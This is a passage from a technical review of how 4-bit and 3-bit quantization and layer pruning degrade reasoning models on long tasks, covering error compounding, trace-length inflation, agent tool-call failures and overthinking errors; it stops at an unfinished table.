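| Unrecoverable errors | Loss at 130 tokens | Loss at 3,200 tokens | Loss at 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 tokens | 0.01% | 0.3% | 2% |
| 1 in 100,000 tokens | 0.1% | 3% | 18% |
| 1 in 10,000 tokens | 1.3% | 27% | 86% |

These rates are hypothetical. At one error in 100,000 tokens, a model would lose about one correct answer on a test of 1,000 short problems, too small a loss to notice. It would lose nearly a fifth of its correct answers if each were 20,000 tokens long, about the average length of a Qwen3-4B trace on AIME.

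By the same formula, a model that scores well on a short test could get almost any score on a long one. Suppose the short test cannot detect a loss smaller than 1%. At 130 tokens per answer, a model could make one unrecoverable error in every 13,000 tokens without the test detecting it. At 20,000 tokens per answer, the same error rate would make it lose 79% of the answers it would otherwise get right.

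### Which changes do the harm?

The formula assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every position and equally harmful. None of this is quite true.

In the data from Khan and colleagues, the median solution reached its first flip at token 2. If the flips had been spread evenly, it would have reached its first at about token 18. The opening words of a solution can vary a great deal without affecting the answer, which may be why the models diverged so early. Disagreements also come in clusters. Felicio tested speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and a larger model keeps those that match its own predictions. A calculation that assumed disagreements were independent overestimated the share of accepted tokens in all 43 pairs of models. For a given flip rate, clustering leaves more outputs with no flips than the formula predicts.

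Flips are also much more common where the model is uncertain. Uncertainty is usually measured by entropy, which is higher when the probability is spread over more tokens. When Khan and colleagues compared positions that flipped with positions that didn't, entropy was higher at the flipped position about 93% of the time. The most uncertain 15% of positions contained 78% of the flips. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) reports that these uncertain positions are often places where the reasoning could take another direction, and where words such as "wait" become more likely.

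In *ReQAT*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that damage at positions where the original model is confident accounts for more of the lost answers than damage where it is uncertain. They studied reasoning models with 4-bit weights, activations and KV cache, and switched between the original and the compressed model from token to token. Using the original model only where it was confident recovered much of the lost accuracy, while using it only where it was uncertain recovered little.

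Because the switching experiment was too slow to run at scale, the researchers also added random noise to an uncompressed model's predictions on AIME 2025. Noise at the quarter of positions where the model was most confident caused a large drop in accuracy, while noise at the most uncertain quarter had a much smaller effect. This test is less convincing than the switching experiment because the noise was proportional to the model's raw scores for each token, which may have made it stronger at confident positions.

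Most of the confident positions are digits and operators. Usually only one digit is right, whereas an uncertain position often has several acceptable words. Compression caused almost no flips at confident positions, but it still raised the probability of the wrong tokens. Suppose the original model gives the correct digit a probability of 99.99% and the compressed model gives it 99.95%. There is no flip, because the correct digit is still by far the most probable. But when the digit is sampled, the chance of a wrong one rises from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. Over 1,000 such digits, the chance of at least one mistake rises from about 10% to 39%.

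The flip rate can therefore include many harmless changes in wording and miss the errors that matter most. The size of the disturbance also varies. *ReSET* (2026) found that quantization made confident predictions less certain but could make very uncertain ones more certain.

The experiment by Khan and colleagues seems to suggest the opposite. When they recomputed only the most uncertain 16% of steps with 8-bit weights, accuracy rose from 55.3% to 62.7%, close to the 8-bit score of 64.0%. With 150 problems, that gain could be due to chance. If it is real, the decoding method may explain why the findings differ. Khan and colleagues always took the most probable token, so a confident position could go wrong only if a different token became the most probable. The errors that Lee and colleagues describe arise when the software samples tokens.

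There is also a question of how many tokens in an output are important enough to ruin it. Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, split an output of *n* tokens into *k* key tokens, such as facts and logical operators, and the rest:

P(correct) ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n − k)

Here e_key is the error rate on key tokens, and e_non is the much lower error rate on the others. They cite work that puts key tokens at 5% to 10% of text, and argue that *k* grows more slowly than *n*. If the number of key decisions stops growing, a longer output is no riskier than a shorter one. That could be true of an essay that makes one argument at length. It seems less likely for a long calculation, where each step adds new digits that have to be right. The 9% figure they rely on most comes from natural text, not reasoning traces, and they acknowledge that nobody has measured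 all the terms of their formula on a single benchmark.

Models can also recover from their errors. In *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models*, Majumdar (2026) shows that the effect of an error depends on what counts as success. If the output has to match a reference token for token, any departure is final, but if only the meaning counts, a paraphrase does no harm. Majumdar's theory assumes that later tokens never undo an earlier error unless an outside checker corrects the text. Reasoning models often check their own work by recalculating a result or trying a second method, so they can correct some errors that the theory treats as final.

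However, checking for mistakes takes more tokens, and the model can make a new mistake at each one. Compression may also weaken the model's ability to notice and correct mistakes. Unrecoverable errors would then become more common even if the flip rate stayed the same, and a teacher-forced test would not detect this.

For these reasons, the formula can't predict accuracy on long problems from a flip rate or a short-test score, but it does provide a baseline. If unrecoverable errors occur at a constant rate, a model that keeps 98% of its correct answers at 2,000 tokens should keep about 82% at 20,000, because 0.98 to the tenth power is about 0.82. A steeper fall would suggest that errors build on each other, while a gentler one would suggest that the model recovers or that key decisions become rarer. However, problems that take 20,000 tokens are usually harder than those that take 2,000, and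 a compressed model may lose more accuracy on hard problems whatever their length, so a steeper fall could also reflect difficulty.

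## What happens to accuracy and length on tasks that need long reasoning?

With 4-bit weights and a careful rounding method, reasoning models usually lose little accuracy on problems that need long reasoning, and their reasoning traces grow by a few percent. At 3 bits, or with crude rounding at 4 bits, some models lose a large share of their correct answers in competition mathematics while their scores on short tests hardly change. Their traces also get longer, sometimes enough to cancel the time saved on each token. Problems that need long reasoning also tend to be harder, so it is difficult to tell how much of the lost accuracy is due to length.

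### Accuracy at 8, 4 and 3 bits

Liu, Sun and colleagues carried out the first broad study of quantized reasoning models in 2025. They tested seven models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. Six were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had trained on the outputs of its much larger R1. Alibaba trained the seventh, QwQ-32B, to reason through reinforcement learning, which rewards right answers. The models wrote out their reasoning on all five benchmarks. The hardest mathematics set, AIME-120, has 120 AIME problems from 2022 to 2025.

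With weights, activations and the KV cache all at 8 bits, the best method lowered each model's average accuracy by less than one point. With only the weights compressed, to 4 bits, AWQ lowered average accuracy by 0.8 points for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and 1.4 points for the 1.5-billion version. At 3 bits, even the better of two methods lowered it by 3.2 and 10.7 points, respectively. Liu and colleagues call an average loss of up to one point lossless and a loss of three or more points risky.

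These averages combine benchmarks that react very differently. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model, quantized with AWQ, scored as follows:

| Benchmark | Original (%) | 4-bit weights (%) | 3-bit weights (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 94.1 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| MATH-500 | 96.0 | 94.6 | 92.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 66.7 | 63.1 | 61.1 |
| LiveCodeBench | 54.5 | 53.4 | 45.2 |
| AIME-120 | 59.2 | 52.5 | 42.5 |

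A developer who tested the 3-bit model only on GSM8K would see a loss of 0.6 points, but the same model lost 16.7 points on AIME-120, more than a quarter of its correct answers. Liu and colleagues report that models lose up to four times as much accuracy on hard tasks as on easy ones. The ratio here is about 27, but it means little because the smaller loss is so close to zero.

Larger models usually lost less, but at 4 bits this one lost 2.6 points on average, more than the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model did.

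The quantization method can also change which model appears more fragile. Liu and colleagues report that QwQ-32B, which was trained with reinforcement learning, is more fragile than the Qwen model of the same size that learned from R1's outputs. On AIME-120, QwQ lost more than the other model with 3-bit AWQ (15 points against 10) but less with 3-bit GPTQ (0.8 points against 4.2). These results don't show that reinforcement learning itself makes a model fragile.

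A "risky" setting may still be the best use of limited memory. The 3-bit versions of the two 32-billion-parameter models took up about 14.5 GB, roughly as much memory as an uncompressed 7-billion-parameter model, but scored about 17 points higher than that model on LiveCodeBench.

### Short and long tests on the same compressed model

Lian and colleagues ran both kinds of test on the same compressed models. Their general group was HellaSwag, PIQA and MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU). The reasoning group was AIME 2025, GSM8K, GPQA-Diamond, LiveCodeBench, MBPP (short programming tasks) and BBH (a mixed set of reasoning puzzles). The table shows some of their results for two Qwen3 models, with changes in percentage points.

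| Model | Compression | General average | Reasoning average | AIME 2025 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit round-to-nearest | +1.7 | −11.3 | 76.7 → 50.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit GPTQ | −3.0 | −0.9 | 76.7 → 73.3 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit AWQ | −0.3 | +0.7 | 76.7 → 80.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3-bit AWQ | −3.3 | −26.8 | 76.7 → 20.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4-bit round-to-nearest | −0.7 | +0.8 | 86.7 → 83.3 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3-bit GPTQ | −1.7 | −0.1 | 86.7 → 83.3 |
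| Qwen3-30B | 3-bit AWQ | −4.3 | −6.4 | 86.7 → 73.3 |

After round-to-nearest quantization, Qwen3-4B answered a third fewer AIME problems correctly and its MBPP score fell from 92% to 65%, even though it did slightly better on the general tests. With 3-bit AWQ, the loss on reasoning tests was eight times the loss on general tests.

Other rows show almost no damage. AWQ at 4 bits left Qwen3-4B about as accurate as before on both groups, and no 4-bit method lowered Qwen3-30B's reasoning average by more than 0.7 points. In both GPTQ rows, the general average fell by more than the reasoning average. So a model with a good short-test score may have a great deal of hidden damage or none.

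Lian and colleagues used small samples, with all 30 AIME problems, 100 questions from each of the other benchmarks, and one greedy answer per question. The fall from 76.7% to 50.0% on AIME means 15 correct answers instead of 23. Differences of one or two points in the table could easily be due to chance, but losses of 11 or 27 points, averaged over 530 questions, are much harder to explain that way.

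The results for a third model, Microsoft's Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, are best left out because some of its scores are unreliable. Even before compression, it scored 0% on the programming benchmark LiveCodeBench, because the test software could not handle the format of its answers, and only 44% on GSM8K, which is implausible for a model that solved 73% of the AIME problems.

The LiveCodeBench scores for Qwen3-4B also look too low. Lian and colleagues measured 15% for the uncompressed model and 34% for one of its 3-bit versions. *Beyond Output Matching* (Tu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports 58% to 60% for retrained 4-bit copies of the same model. If LiveCodeBench is left out of the average, the reasoning loss becomes 14.3 points for round-to-nearest and 29.5 for 3-bit AWQ, which makes the contrast with the general tests slightly stronger.

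Tu and colleagues also give better evidence on AIME 2025, because they averaged 16 attempts at each problem. They stored weights and activations in NVFP4, a 4-bit format for recent NVIDIA chips. Without retraining, Qwen3-4B's score fell from 79.6% to 62.9%. The score of NVIDIA's larger Nemotron-3-Nano-30B fell less, from 89.1% to 85.0%, but some of that model's layers stayed at 16 bits.

### How much longer the traces get

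Lian and colleagues measured the change in output length with a ratio that they call the CoT Token Inflation Ratio:

token inflation = (average trace length after compression − average trace length before) / average trace length before × 100%

The percentage increase, calculated for each of the six reasoning benchmarks and then averaged, ranged from 3.7% to 43.0% at 4 bits and from 19.0% to 292.1% at 3 bits. Round-to-nearest caused the two largest average increases at 4 bits, 42.5% for Qwen3-4B and 43.0% for Qwen3-30B. No other 4-bit method exceeded 14.4%.

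Accuracy can miss this cost completely. Round-to-nearest raised the reasoning average of Qwen3-30B by 0.8 points, while its traces grew by 43%.

The largest increases in length at 3 bits were on programming tasks that normally need little reasoning. With AWQ, Qwen3-4B's average trace grew from 4,692 tokens to 49,609 on MBPP, and from 21,307 to 30,924 on AIME. The tenfold increase on MBPP suggests that many of those outputs continued without making progress.

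Liu and colleagues found longer outputs only under some quantization settings. Their abstract seems to contradict the findings above because it states, without this detail, that quantized models do not write longer outputs. Output length stayed close to the original with 4-bit weights, with a 4-bit cache, and with 8 bits throughout. It rose with 3-bit weights and with 4 bits for weights, activations and cache, especially in the 1.5-billion-parameter model. They measured length only with the method that had worked best for each type of quantization, so their 4-bit result does not cover crude rounding.

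Later measurements are consistent with both papers. In *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote an average of 9,000 tokens before compression, 9,300 to 9,600 with 4-bit weights, and 11,000 with 3-bit weights. *Post-Training Quantization of OpenPangu Models for Efficient Deployment on Atlas A2* (2025) found that 8-bit quantization barely changed trace length on short programming tasks in most settings.

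Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, ran the most precise test, giving Qwen3-8B all 1,319 GSM8K problems three times each. With 4-bit weights, the average trace grew from 2,051 to 2,111 tokens, about 3%, and accuracy went from 94.1% to 94.6%. With this many problems, 3% is a real difference, but the length for a single question varied by about 19% between runs anyway, so a user would not notice the change. GSM8K is an easy test, however, so this result is weak evidence about competition problems.

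Lian and colleagues tested whether compressed models write longer traces only because they fail more often. Failure could lengthen traces, since wrong answers took 2.4 times as many tokens as right ones in the uncompressed Qwen3-8B. The researchers split the questions by whether the original Qwen3-30B had answered correctly and found that length inflation was greater on the ones it had got right. They conclude that the compressed model needs extra tokens to reach answers that the original reached more directly.

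The weakness of that check is that selecting right answers, which take fewer tokens, also selects questions where the original happened to write a short trace. Even the original would probably write longer traces on those questions in a second run. Helcig and colleagues avoided most of this problem by comparing only questions that both models answered correctly in all three runs. The 4-bit traces were still about 3% longer, so part of the increase does come from correct answers.

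The calibration text can matter as much as the quantization method. When Lian and colleagues quantized Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ, calibrating on Wikipedia text gave an average accuracy of 28% and traces of about 30,000 tokens. Calibrating on mathematical reasoning traces written by the original model gave 65% and 12,000 tokens. Liu and colleagues found a smaller accuracy gain with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where 3-bit GPTQ averaged 28.3% after calibration on Wikipedia text and 38.1% after calibration on mathematical reasoning. AWQ gained only 1.8 points from the same change.

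Telling the model to be brief worked less well. When Lian and colleagues told the 4-bit Qwen3-4B not to restate earlier steps, its MBPP traces shrank from 5,380 to 3,767 tokens, but its accuracy fell from 90% to 81%.

### What the extra tokens cost

Token inflation reduces the gain in speed as follows:

overall speedup = speedup per token / (1 + token inflation)

Lian and colleagues measured a speedup per token of 1.2 to 1.4 times for 4-bit weights. If the speedup is 1.3 times and the compressed model generates 12% more tokens, the average for Qwen3-4B under 4-bit GPTQ, the overall speedup is 1.3 / 1.12, or 1.16 times. With 42.5% more tokens, the average under round-to-nearest, it is 1.3 / 1.425, or 0.91 times, so the compressed model takes about 10% longer than the original. With 30% more tokens, both models take the same time.

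The result depends on the mix of tasks, because the 42.5% is an average of six percentages. BBH's traces doubled in length, which raises the average, but they are fairly short. If a user asked equal numbers of questions from all six benchmarks, total tokens would rise by 28.6%, and the compressed model would finish in almost exactly the same time as the original.

Lian and colleagues also saw the gain disappear in practice, when Qwen3-4B took 285 seconds to complete BBH at 16 bits and 292 at 4 bits. The gain on long traces may be smaller than the formula suggests, because they measured the speedup per token on outputs of only 128 tokens. As a trace grows, the hardware spends more of its time reading the KV cache, which 4-bit weights do not shrink.

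On a busy server, a small increase in trace length can cause a larger increase in waiting time. Lian and colleagues simulated this by changing the trace length of Qwen3-30B on a server handling 64 requests at once. When traces were 10% longer, the tenth of users who waited longest for visible output waited at least 1,400 seconds, up by a third from at least 1,050. The server also completed about 15% fewer requests per second.

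A 4-bit model still needs less memory than the original, so even when it is no faster, it may be worth using if the original does not fit on the available hardware.

### Removing layers

Layer pruning can do more damage than 4-bit quantization, even when a developer removes only a few layers. In *When Fewer Layers Break More Chains* (2025), Wang, Lyu and colleagues removed one to three of Qwen3-8B's 36 layers by deleting the layers that change the model's internal values least, deleting layers from the end, or merging neighbouring layers. With the first method, the MMLU score fell only gradually as they deleted more layers, but the AIME 2024 score dropped sharply after one layer and was close to zero once 10% of the layers were gone.

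Their main experiment varied how many tokens the model could use for thinking. The AIME scores below are averages over the three pruning methods.

| Thinking tokens allowed | One layer removed (%) | Two layers removed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 35.2 | 7.8 |
| 2,048 | 35.9 | 10.7 |
| 8,192 | 44.8 | 14.8 |

Removing a second layer lowered the score by about 30 points at the largest budget. Extra thinking time did not make up for the loss, since the model with two layers removed did worse with 8,192 tokens than the model with one removed did with 512.

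The damage from removing one layer is less clear. Wang and colleagues describe it as a collapse in their opening comparison, but in their main experiment Qwen3-8B still improved with more thinking time after losing one layer. On GPQA-Diamond it matched or slightly beat the original model. A smaller reasoning model, s1.1-7B, benefited much less from longer thinking after losing one layer. The AIME 2024 scores are rough because the test has only 30 problems and even the largest thinking budget was well below the length that Qwen3 models normally use on AIME.

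Jing, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving the Chain-of-Thought Compressibility of Pruned Reasoning Models*, report that another pruned reasoning model lost 1.9 points of accuracy on GSM8K, 3.1 on MATH-500 and 14.0 on AIME. Its traces lengthened most on GSM8K, where accuracy fell least. The average trace there more than doubled, from 386 to 799 tokens, compared with increases of 15.5% on MATH-500 and 24.8% on AIME.

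On GSM8K, nearly all the added length came from outputs that finished normally. The model wrote twice as much but still usually reached the right answer. On AIME, the share of outputs that hit the token limit rose by 13.1 points, and accuracy fell by a similar 14.0 points. Many of the lost AIME answers may therefore be ones the model never finished, and a larger limit might recover some of them.

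### Agents that use tools

An agent is a model that works through a task in many steps, calling tools such as a database or a program runner and reading the results. Its total output can be very long even if each step is short. Unlike a model solving an AIME problem, it also gets feedback, so it has more chances to correct a mistake.

Lian and colleagues tested this with a benchmark of multi-turn tool use, applying GPTQ to both Qwen3 models.

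| Model | Weights | Accuracy (%) | Reasoning tokens | Tool calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 16-bit | 52.1 | 6,556 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 4-bit | 50.9 | 7,425 | 7.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 3-bit | 31.4 | 7,455 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 16-bit | 55.9 | 5,351 | 7.4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 4-bit | 54.1 | 5,488 | 7.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 3-bit | 47.3 | 6,611 | 7.5 |

The 3-bit models lost much more here than on the single-question reasoning tests. Qwen3-4B lost 20.7 points, compared with 5.4 on its reasoning average, and Qwen3-30B lost 8.6, compared with 0.1. The number of tool calls barely changed, so counting them would not have revealed the problem.

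Agents' final scores usually don't drop much when model weights are compressed to 4 bits. *Flat Score, Amplified Failures* (Jang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested six Gemma and Qwen models on a benchmark in which the agent helps a simulated customer, with 456 conversations for each combination of model, subject area and number of bits. The 4-bit weights didn't change the score by more than chance could explain in any of the ten combinations of model and subject area.

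After compression, Gemma-4-31B's score on telecom problems fell only from 66.7% to 65.4%, but the share of its tool calls that named a tool outside its own list rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. Most of these tools existed, but only the customer could use them. The benchmark allows ten failed calls per conversation, and the model usually recovered before reaching that limit.

Jang and colleagues then recalculated the scores from their logs, counting a conversation as a success only if it had at most two failed calls. The gap between the 16-bit and 4-bit versions grew from 1.3 to 16.7 points. No other combination showed a similar increase. A second model, Qwen-3.5-27B, also made significantly more wrong calls at 4 bits, but these were still only about 1% of its calls. The benchmark's tolerance of failed calls had hidden serious damage in one case out of ten, and most of the other cases had little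 damage.

Coding agents show a similar change in behaviour. Mehboob, Shafique and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of four models on contest programming problems, letting each agent run its code and revise it. They found no statistically significant loss of accuracy. With AWQ, though, the smallest model came to depend on feedback from running its code, even though it solved almost as many problems overall. The number it solved without running any code fell from 17 to none, while the number it solved after running code rose from 10 to 25.

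This is weak evidence that accuracy was unharmed, because the original models solved only 5% to 14% of the problems, which left little room for accuracy to fall. The largest drop, from 13.9% to 10.7%, narrowly missed statistical significance. These were also ordinary coding models, not ones trained to write long reasoning traces.

Compressed agents can also use more tokens on tasks they complete. In *SteerDistill* (2026), the original agent wrote an average of 3,900 tokens per successful customer-service task, while agents quantized with standard methods wrote between 4,100 and 5,200.

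*Towards Efficient Agents* (2025) reports harm even at 8 bits. On a set of very difficult expert questions, 8-bit weights and activations made each step of a research agent 45% faster, but the agent needed 3.5 times as many retries and took longer overall. This conflicts with the 8-bit results from Liu et al. and Jang et al. The cause may be that this agent needs exactly formatted tool calls, and the result would need to be replicated before anyone treated 8-bit storage as unsafe for agents.

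A single agent score is hard to interpret because small choices in the test can reverse the result. Hu (2026), in *Quantization Effects on Tool-Failure Recovery Vary Across Prompts and Evaluation Designs*, compared how well 8-bit and 4-bit models recovered when a tool temporarily failed. With one prompt, the 4-bit version of Llama-3.1-8B led by 17.5 points when Hu scored each version only on the tasks it could complete when no tool failed. The two versions tied when Hu scored them on the same tasks. The 8-bit version led by 28.3 points when Hu counted success from start to finish. The study used only 20 tasks.

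### Is it the length or the difficulty?

Problems that need longer reasoning are usually harder, so the larger losses on AIME may have little to do with length. Scores before compression also differ between benchmarks, which makes the losses hard to compare.

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* gives accuracy and length for its 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, so its results allow a rough check. Retention is the compressed model's score as a percentage of the original's. The last column uses the compounding formula from the previous section and assumes that the per-token error rate that would explain the GSM8K loss also holds on the longer tests.

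| Benchmark | Original length (tokens) | Original (%) | 3-bit GPTQ (%) | Retention | Retention at a constant error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 1,900 | 91.1 | 90.1 | 99% | 99% |
| MATH | 3,900 | 93.2 | 91.0 | 98% | 98% |
| GPQA | 9,900 | 50.0 | 41.9 | 84% | 94% |
| AIME | 12,700 | 45.6 | 30.0 | 66% | 93% |
| LiveCodeBench | 16,500 | 37.7 | 27.2 | 72% | 91% |

The model lost far more on the three longest tests than a constant error rate predicts. The GSM8K loss is small enough that it could be partly due to chance, but even if true retention there were 97%, the formula would predict 82% on AIME, well above the observed 66%. Either errors build on each other as the trace grows, or they do more harm on harder problems.

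LiveCodeBench has longer outputs than AIME but higher retention, so length alone does not explain the order. GPQA's 84% retention is misleading because guessing would score 25%. Correcting for guessing, as Zhou and colleagues do in their own comparisons, lowers it to 68%, about the same as AIME's. The corrected figure is still uncertain, because a 4-bit version of the model scored 58.1% on GPQA, eight points above the original.

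A model's starting score also affects how much its accuracy drops. A model that answers 96% of questions correctly can probably handle most of them easily, so a small loss of ability changes few results. At 59%, many more questions are near the limit of the model's ability. Comparing odds, the number of right answers for each wrong one, is one way to allow for this.

With 3-bit AWQ, the 70-billion-parameter Llama model lost 16.7 points on AIME-120 and only 4.0 on MATH-500. But its odds of answering correctly roughly halved on both tests, from 1.45 to 0.74 on AIME-120 and from 24 to 11.5 on MATH-500. Its odds on GSM8K fell by only a tenth, so a gap between easy and hard tests remains. Measuring in odds also does not always make the losses on AIME-120 and MATH-500 about equal. Under the same compression, QwQ-32B's odds halved on AIME-120 but fell by only a tenth on MATH-500.

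Comparing easy and hard questions within a benchmark removes some of these differences. Liu and colleagues found that a 14-billion-parameter model with 4-bit weights, activations and cache did about as well as the original on MATH-500 overall, but lost more than two points on the hardest of its five levels. In the NVFP4 tests by Tu and colleagues, Qwen3-4B kept its score on easy LiveCodeBench problems but lost accuracy on medium and hard ones. Chen and colleagues found that retrained low-bit models retained less of the original models' accuracy on long tasks than on short ones. Harder problems still take longer traces, however, so none of these results separates the effect of difficulty from that of length.

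Some evidence suggests that the harm depends on how difficult the problems are. The pruned model whose GSM8K traces doubled in length lost only 1.9 points on that benchmark, so writing more did little harm when the problems were easy. But 799 tokens is still a short trace, so we can infer little from this result about what happens after 10,000 tokens.

Other evidence suggests that length contributes to the accuracy loss. Liu and colleagues kept the problems the same but varied how long the models thought, either by stopping them early or by adding the word "wait" to make them continue. Longer thinking generally helped, but it helped the quantized models less than the originals. Errors building up along the trace would explain this, although a weaker model might also make poorer use of extra time for other reasons.

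*Lost in Rounding* (2026) provides the clearest case. It tested two hybrid reasoning models. Some layers of a hybrid model keep a running summary of the earlier text, called a recurrent state, and update it at every token. The experiment stored this state at 16-bit instead of 32-bit precision, leaving the questions and the models' weights unchanged. It compared rounding to the nearest value with stochastic rounding, which rounds up or down at random so that the errors average out over many steps.

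| NVIDIA Nemotron-Nano-9B-v2 on LiveCodeBench | 32-bit state | 16-bit, nearest | 16-bit, stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 58.3% | 45.7% | 59.4% |
| Outputs that hit the token limit (of 350) | 36 | 162 | 30 |

Ordinary rounding lowered accuracy by 12.6 points and made traces about 37% longer. Stochastic rounding removed the whole loss with the same number of bits. Qwen3.5-9B showed the same pattern: it scored 46.3% at 32 bits, 32.9% with ordinary rounding and 45.4% with stochastic rounding. The problems were identical, so difficulty can't explain the difference. A single stochastic rounding is no more accurate than an ordinary one, so the harm must have come from small errors that accumulated over thousands of tokens. Standard transformers have no recurrent state, however, so their errors would have to accumulate through the generated text and the KV cache instead.

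## What goes wrong inside the long output?

A compressed reasoning model can get a long problem wrong in four ways that a benchmark score does not distinguish. It can make a reasoning mistake and give the answer that follows from it. It can write the correct answer partway through and then drop it, which is an overthinking error. It can enter a repetition loop, writing the same passage over and over. It can also keep going until it uses up its token budget. These failures can overlap, as when a model finds the right answer but drops it, starts to loop and runs out of tokens.

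A compressed model that reasons wrongly has lost ability, so its developer has to compress it less or train it again. If a model reaches right answers but doesn't stop, a small change to the way it generates text might be enough to repair it. Three studies from 2026 argue that much of the damage is a failure to stop. Their data show that severely compressed models do have this problem, but that it explains only part of the lost accuracy, and very little of it on the hardest tests.

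### Correct answers that the model abandons

*Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* classified the errors of one small model, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen. The researchers labelled some of its wrong MATH-500 answers by hand, adjusted GPT-5's instructions until its labels matched their own more than 95% of the time, and then had GPT-5 label the rest.

| Version | Accuracy | Average trace (tokens) | Wrong answers (of 500) | Overthinking errors | Share of wrong answers |
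|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.6% | 5,200 | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 71.6% | 6,800 | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| 4-bit weights, activations and cache | 66.4% | 8,000 | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 47.0% | 23,400 | 265 | 139 | 52% |

One question asked for the largest eight-digit binary number, written in base ten. The original model worked out 255 and finished after about 1,100 tokens. The 3-bit AWQ model also worked out 255, but its output then turned to whether "eight-digit" might mean something else, and it never gave a final answer.

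At 3 bits, AWQ multiplied overthinking errors by seven and made them the majority. GPTQ doubled them, but it also doubled the other errors, so the share due to overthinking hardly changed. Quantizing to 3 bits therefore doesn't always shift errors toward overthinking. The AWQ case is also unusually bad, since 3-bit AWQ lowered the MATH-500 score of the 7-billion-parameter version of the model by only 2.0 points and that of the 14-billion version by 1.6.

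Errors without overthinking also rose, from 53 to 126 under AWQ. According to the online summary of *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, logical and arithmetic errors stayed roughly flat, so most of the increase must be in the remaining category, which covers badly formatted answers, invented conditions and anything else. Traces that ran on without reaching the right answer may have been counted there.

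The labelling rule probably inflates the overthinking count. The researchers told GPT-5 to choose "overthinking" whenever the model found the correct answer at any point but did not give it as its final answer. If the model reached the right value once, doubted it for a good reason and then made an arithmetic mistake, the trace would count as overthinking. A trace of 23,400 tokens also has many more chances to contain the right number than one of 5,200, even if the model is only trying out possibilities. The researchers did not measure where in the trace the correct answer first appeared, so their data can't show how firmly the model had settled on it.

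### Do words like "wait" cause the extra length?

To find out why the traces grow, the researchers gave the original and the 3-bit AWQ model the same preceding text and measured the KL divergence between their predictions at each position. They then grouped the positions by the token the compressed model wrote there and averaged the divergence within each group. "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe" were among the tokens with the highest averages, while digits, operators and formatting symbols had the lowest.

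Their explanation is that where the original model is uncertain about the next token, a small rounding error can make the compressed model choose "wait" and start another line of reasoning instead of finishing. KL divergence rose with the original model's uncertainty, with a rank correlation of 0.92. Hesitation words were also two to four times as likely to be among the 20 most probable tokens at the most uncertain fifth of positions as elsewhere.

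This evidence is suggestive, but it isn't specific to hesitation. The list of high-divergence tokens also contains "the", "using", "sum" and "Therefore", as one would expect if compression disturbs every uncertain choice. KL divergence also measures only how much a prediction changed, so it can't show whether "wait" became more or less probable.

The researchers therefore tested the idea by making hesitation words harder to choose. A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token before turning the scores into probabilities. At each step they subtracted a fixed penalty λ from the scores of 50 hesitation words:

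new score = old score − λ

Subtracting a penalty λ from a word's logit divides its odds relative to the unpenalized tokens by e^λ. If "wait" has a probability of 30% and the other 70% belongs to unpenalized tokens, a penalty of 1 lowers it to about 14%, and a penalty of 4 lowers it to under 1%.

Across six types of quantization and five benchmarks, the penalty shortened the small model's traces by 12% to 23%, depending on the penalty's strength, and on average did not lower accuracy. The largest gain came with 3-bit AWQ, where the damage was worst. There, MATH-500 accuracy rose from 47.0% to 61.2%, the average trace fell from 23,400 tokens to 12,900, and overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58. Other errors rose only slightly, from 126 to 136, so most of the traces that no longer failed by overthinking ended in a right answer.

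Two control experiments penalized other sets of 50 tokens. Penalizing random tokens made almost no difference, while penalizing the tokens with the lowest KL divergence lengthened traces by up to 41% and lowered accuracy by up to 9.5 points. Both controls are weaker evidence than they seem. The random set included "goalie" and "preseason", which would rarely appear in a mathematics solution, so penalizing them could not have had much effect. The low-divergence set included "Final", "Answer", the marker that ends the reasoning and the one that ends the whole output, and making those less probable would lengthen any model's output.

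A better comparison is the set of 50 high-divergence tokens, which mixes hesitation words with common ones such as "so" and "the". Weak penalties on these tokens also shortened the traces, but stronger ones reduced accuracy. When the researchers instead made hesitation words more probable, traces grew by up to 445% and accuracy fell by up to 34 points, which shows that these words affect how long a model reasons.

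It is less clear that they explain the damage from compression. The penalty shortened the traces of the uncompressed small model by 9% and raised its average accuracy by 2.1 points, so part of the benefit is unrelated to quantization. The reported accuracy gains are also biased upward, because the researchers tried eight penalty strengths and reported the best one for each version of the model. In their summary, they describe the penalty as a diagnostic, not a method they recommend.

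The switching experiment by Lee and colleagues also suggests a different conclusion, since it recovered much more accuracy at confident positions than at uncertain ones. They studied other models under a different type of compression, so the two results do not strictly conflict. Perhaps errors at uncertain positions mainly make the trace longer, while errors at confident positions make the answer wrong.

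### Pruned models that do not finish

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *To Reason but Not to Stop*, pruned six reasoning models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and gave them 16,384 tokens per problem. Their main test used the 262 problems from the two hardest levels of MATH-500. To see what pruning had broken, they looked only at the answers that the original model had got right. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, pruned with SparseGPT:

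| Sparsity | Still correct | Did not finish | Finished but wrong | Accuracy among finished answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
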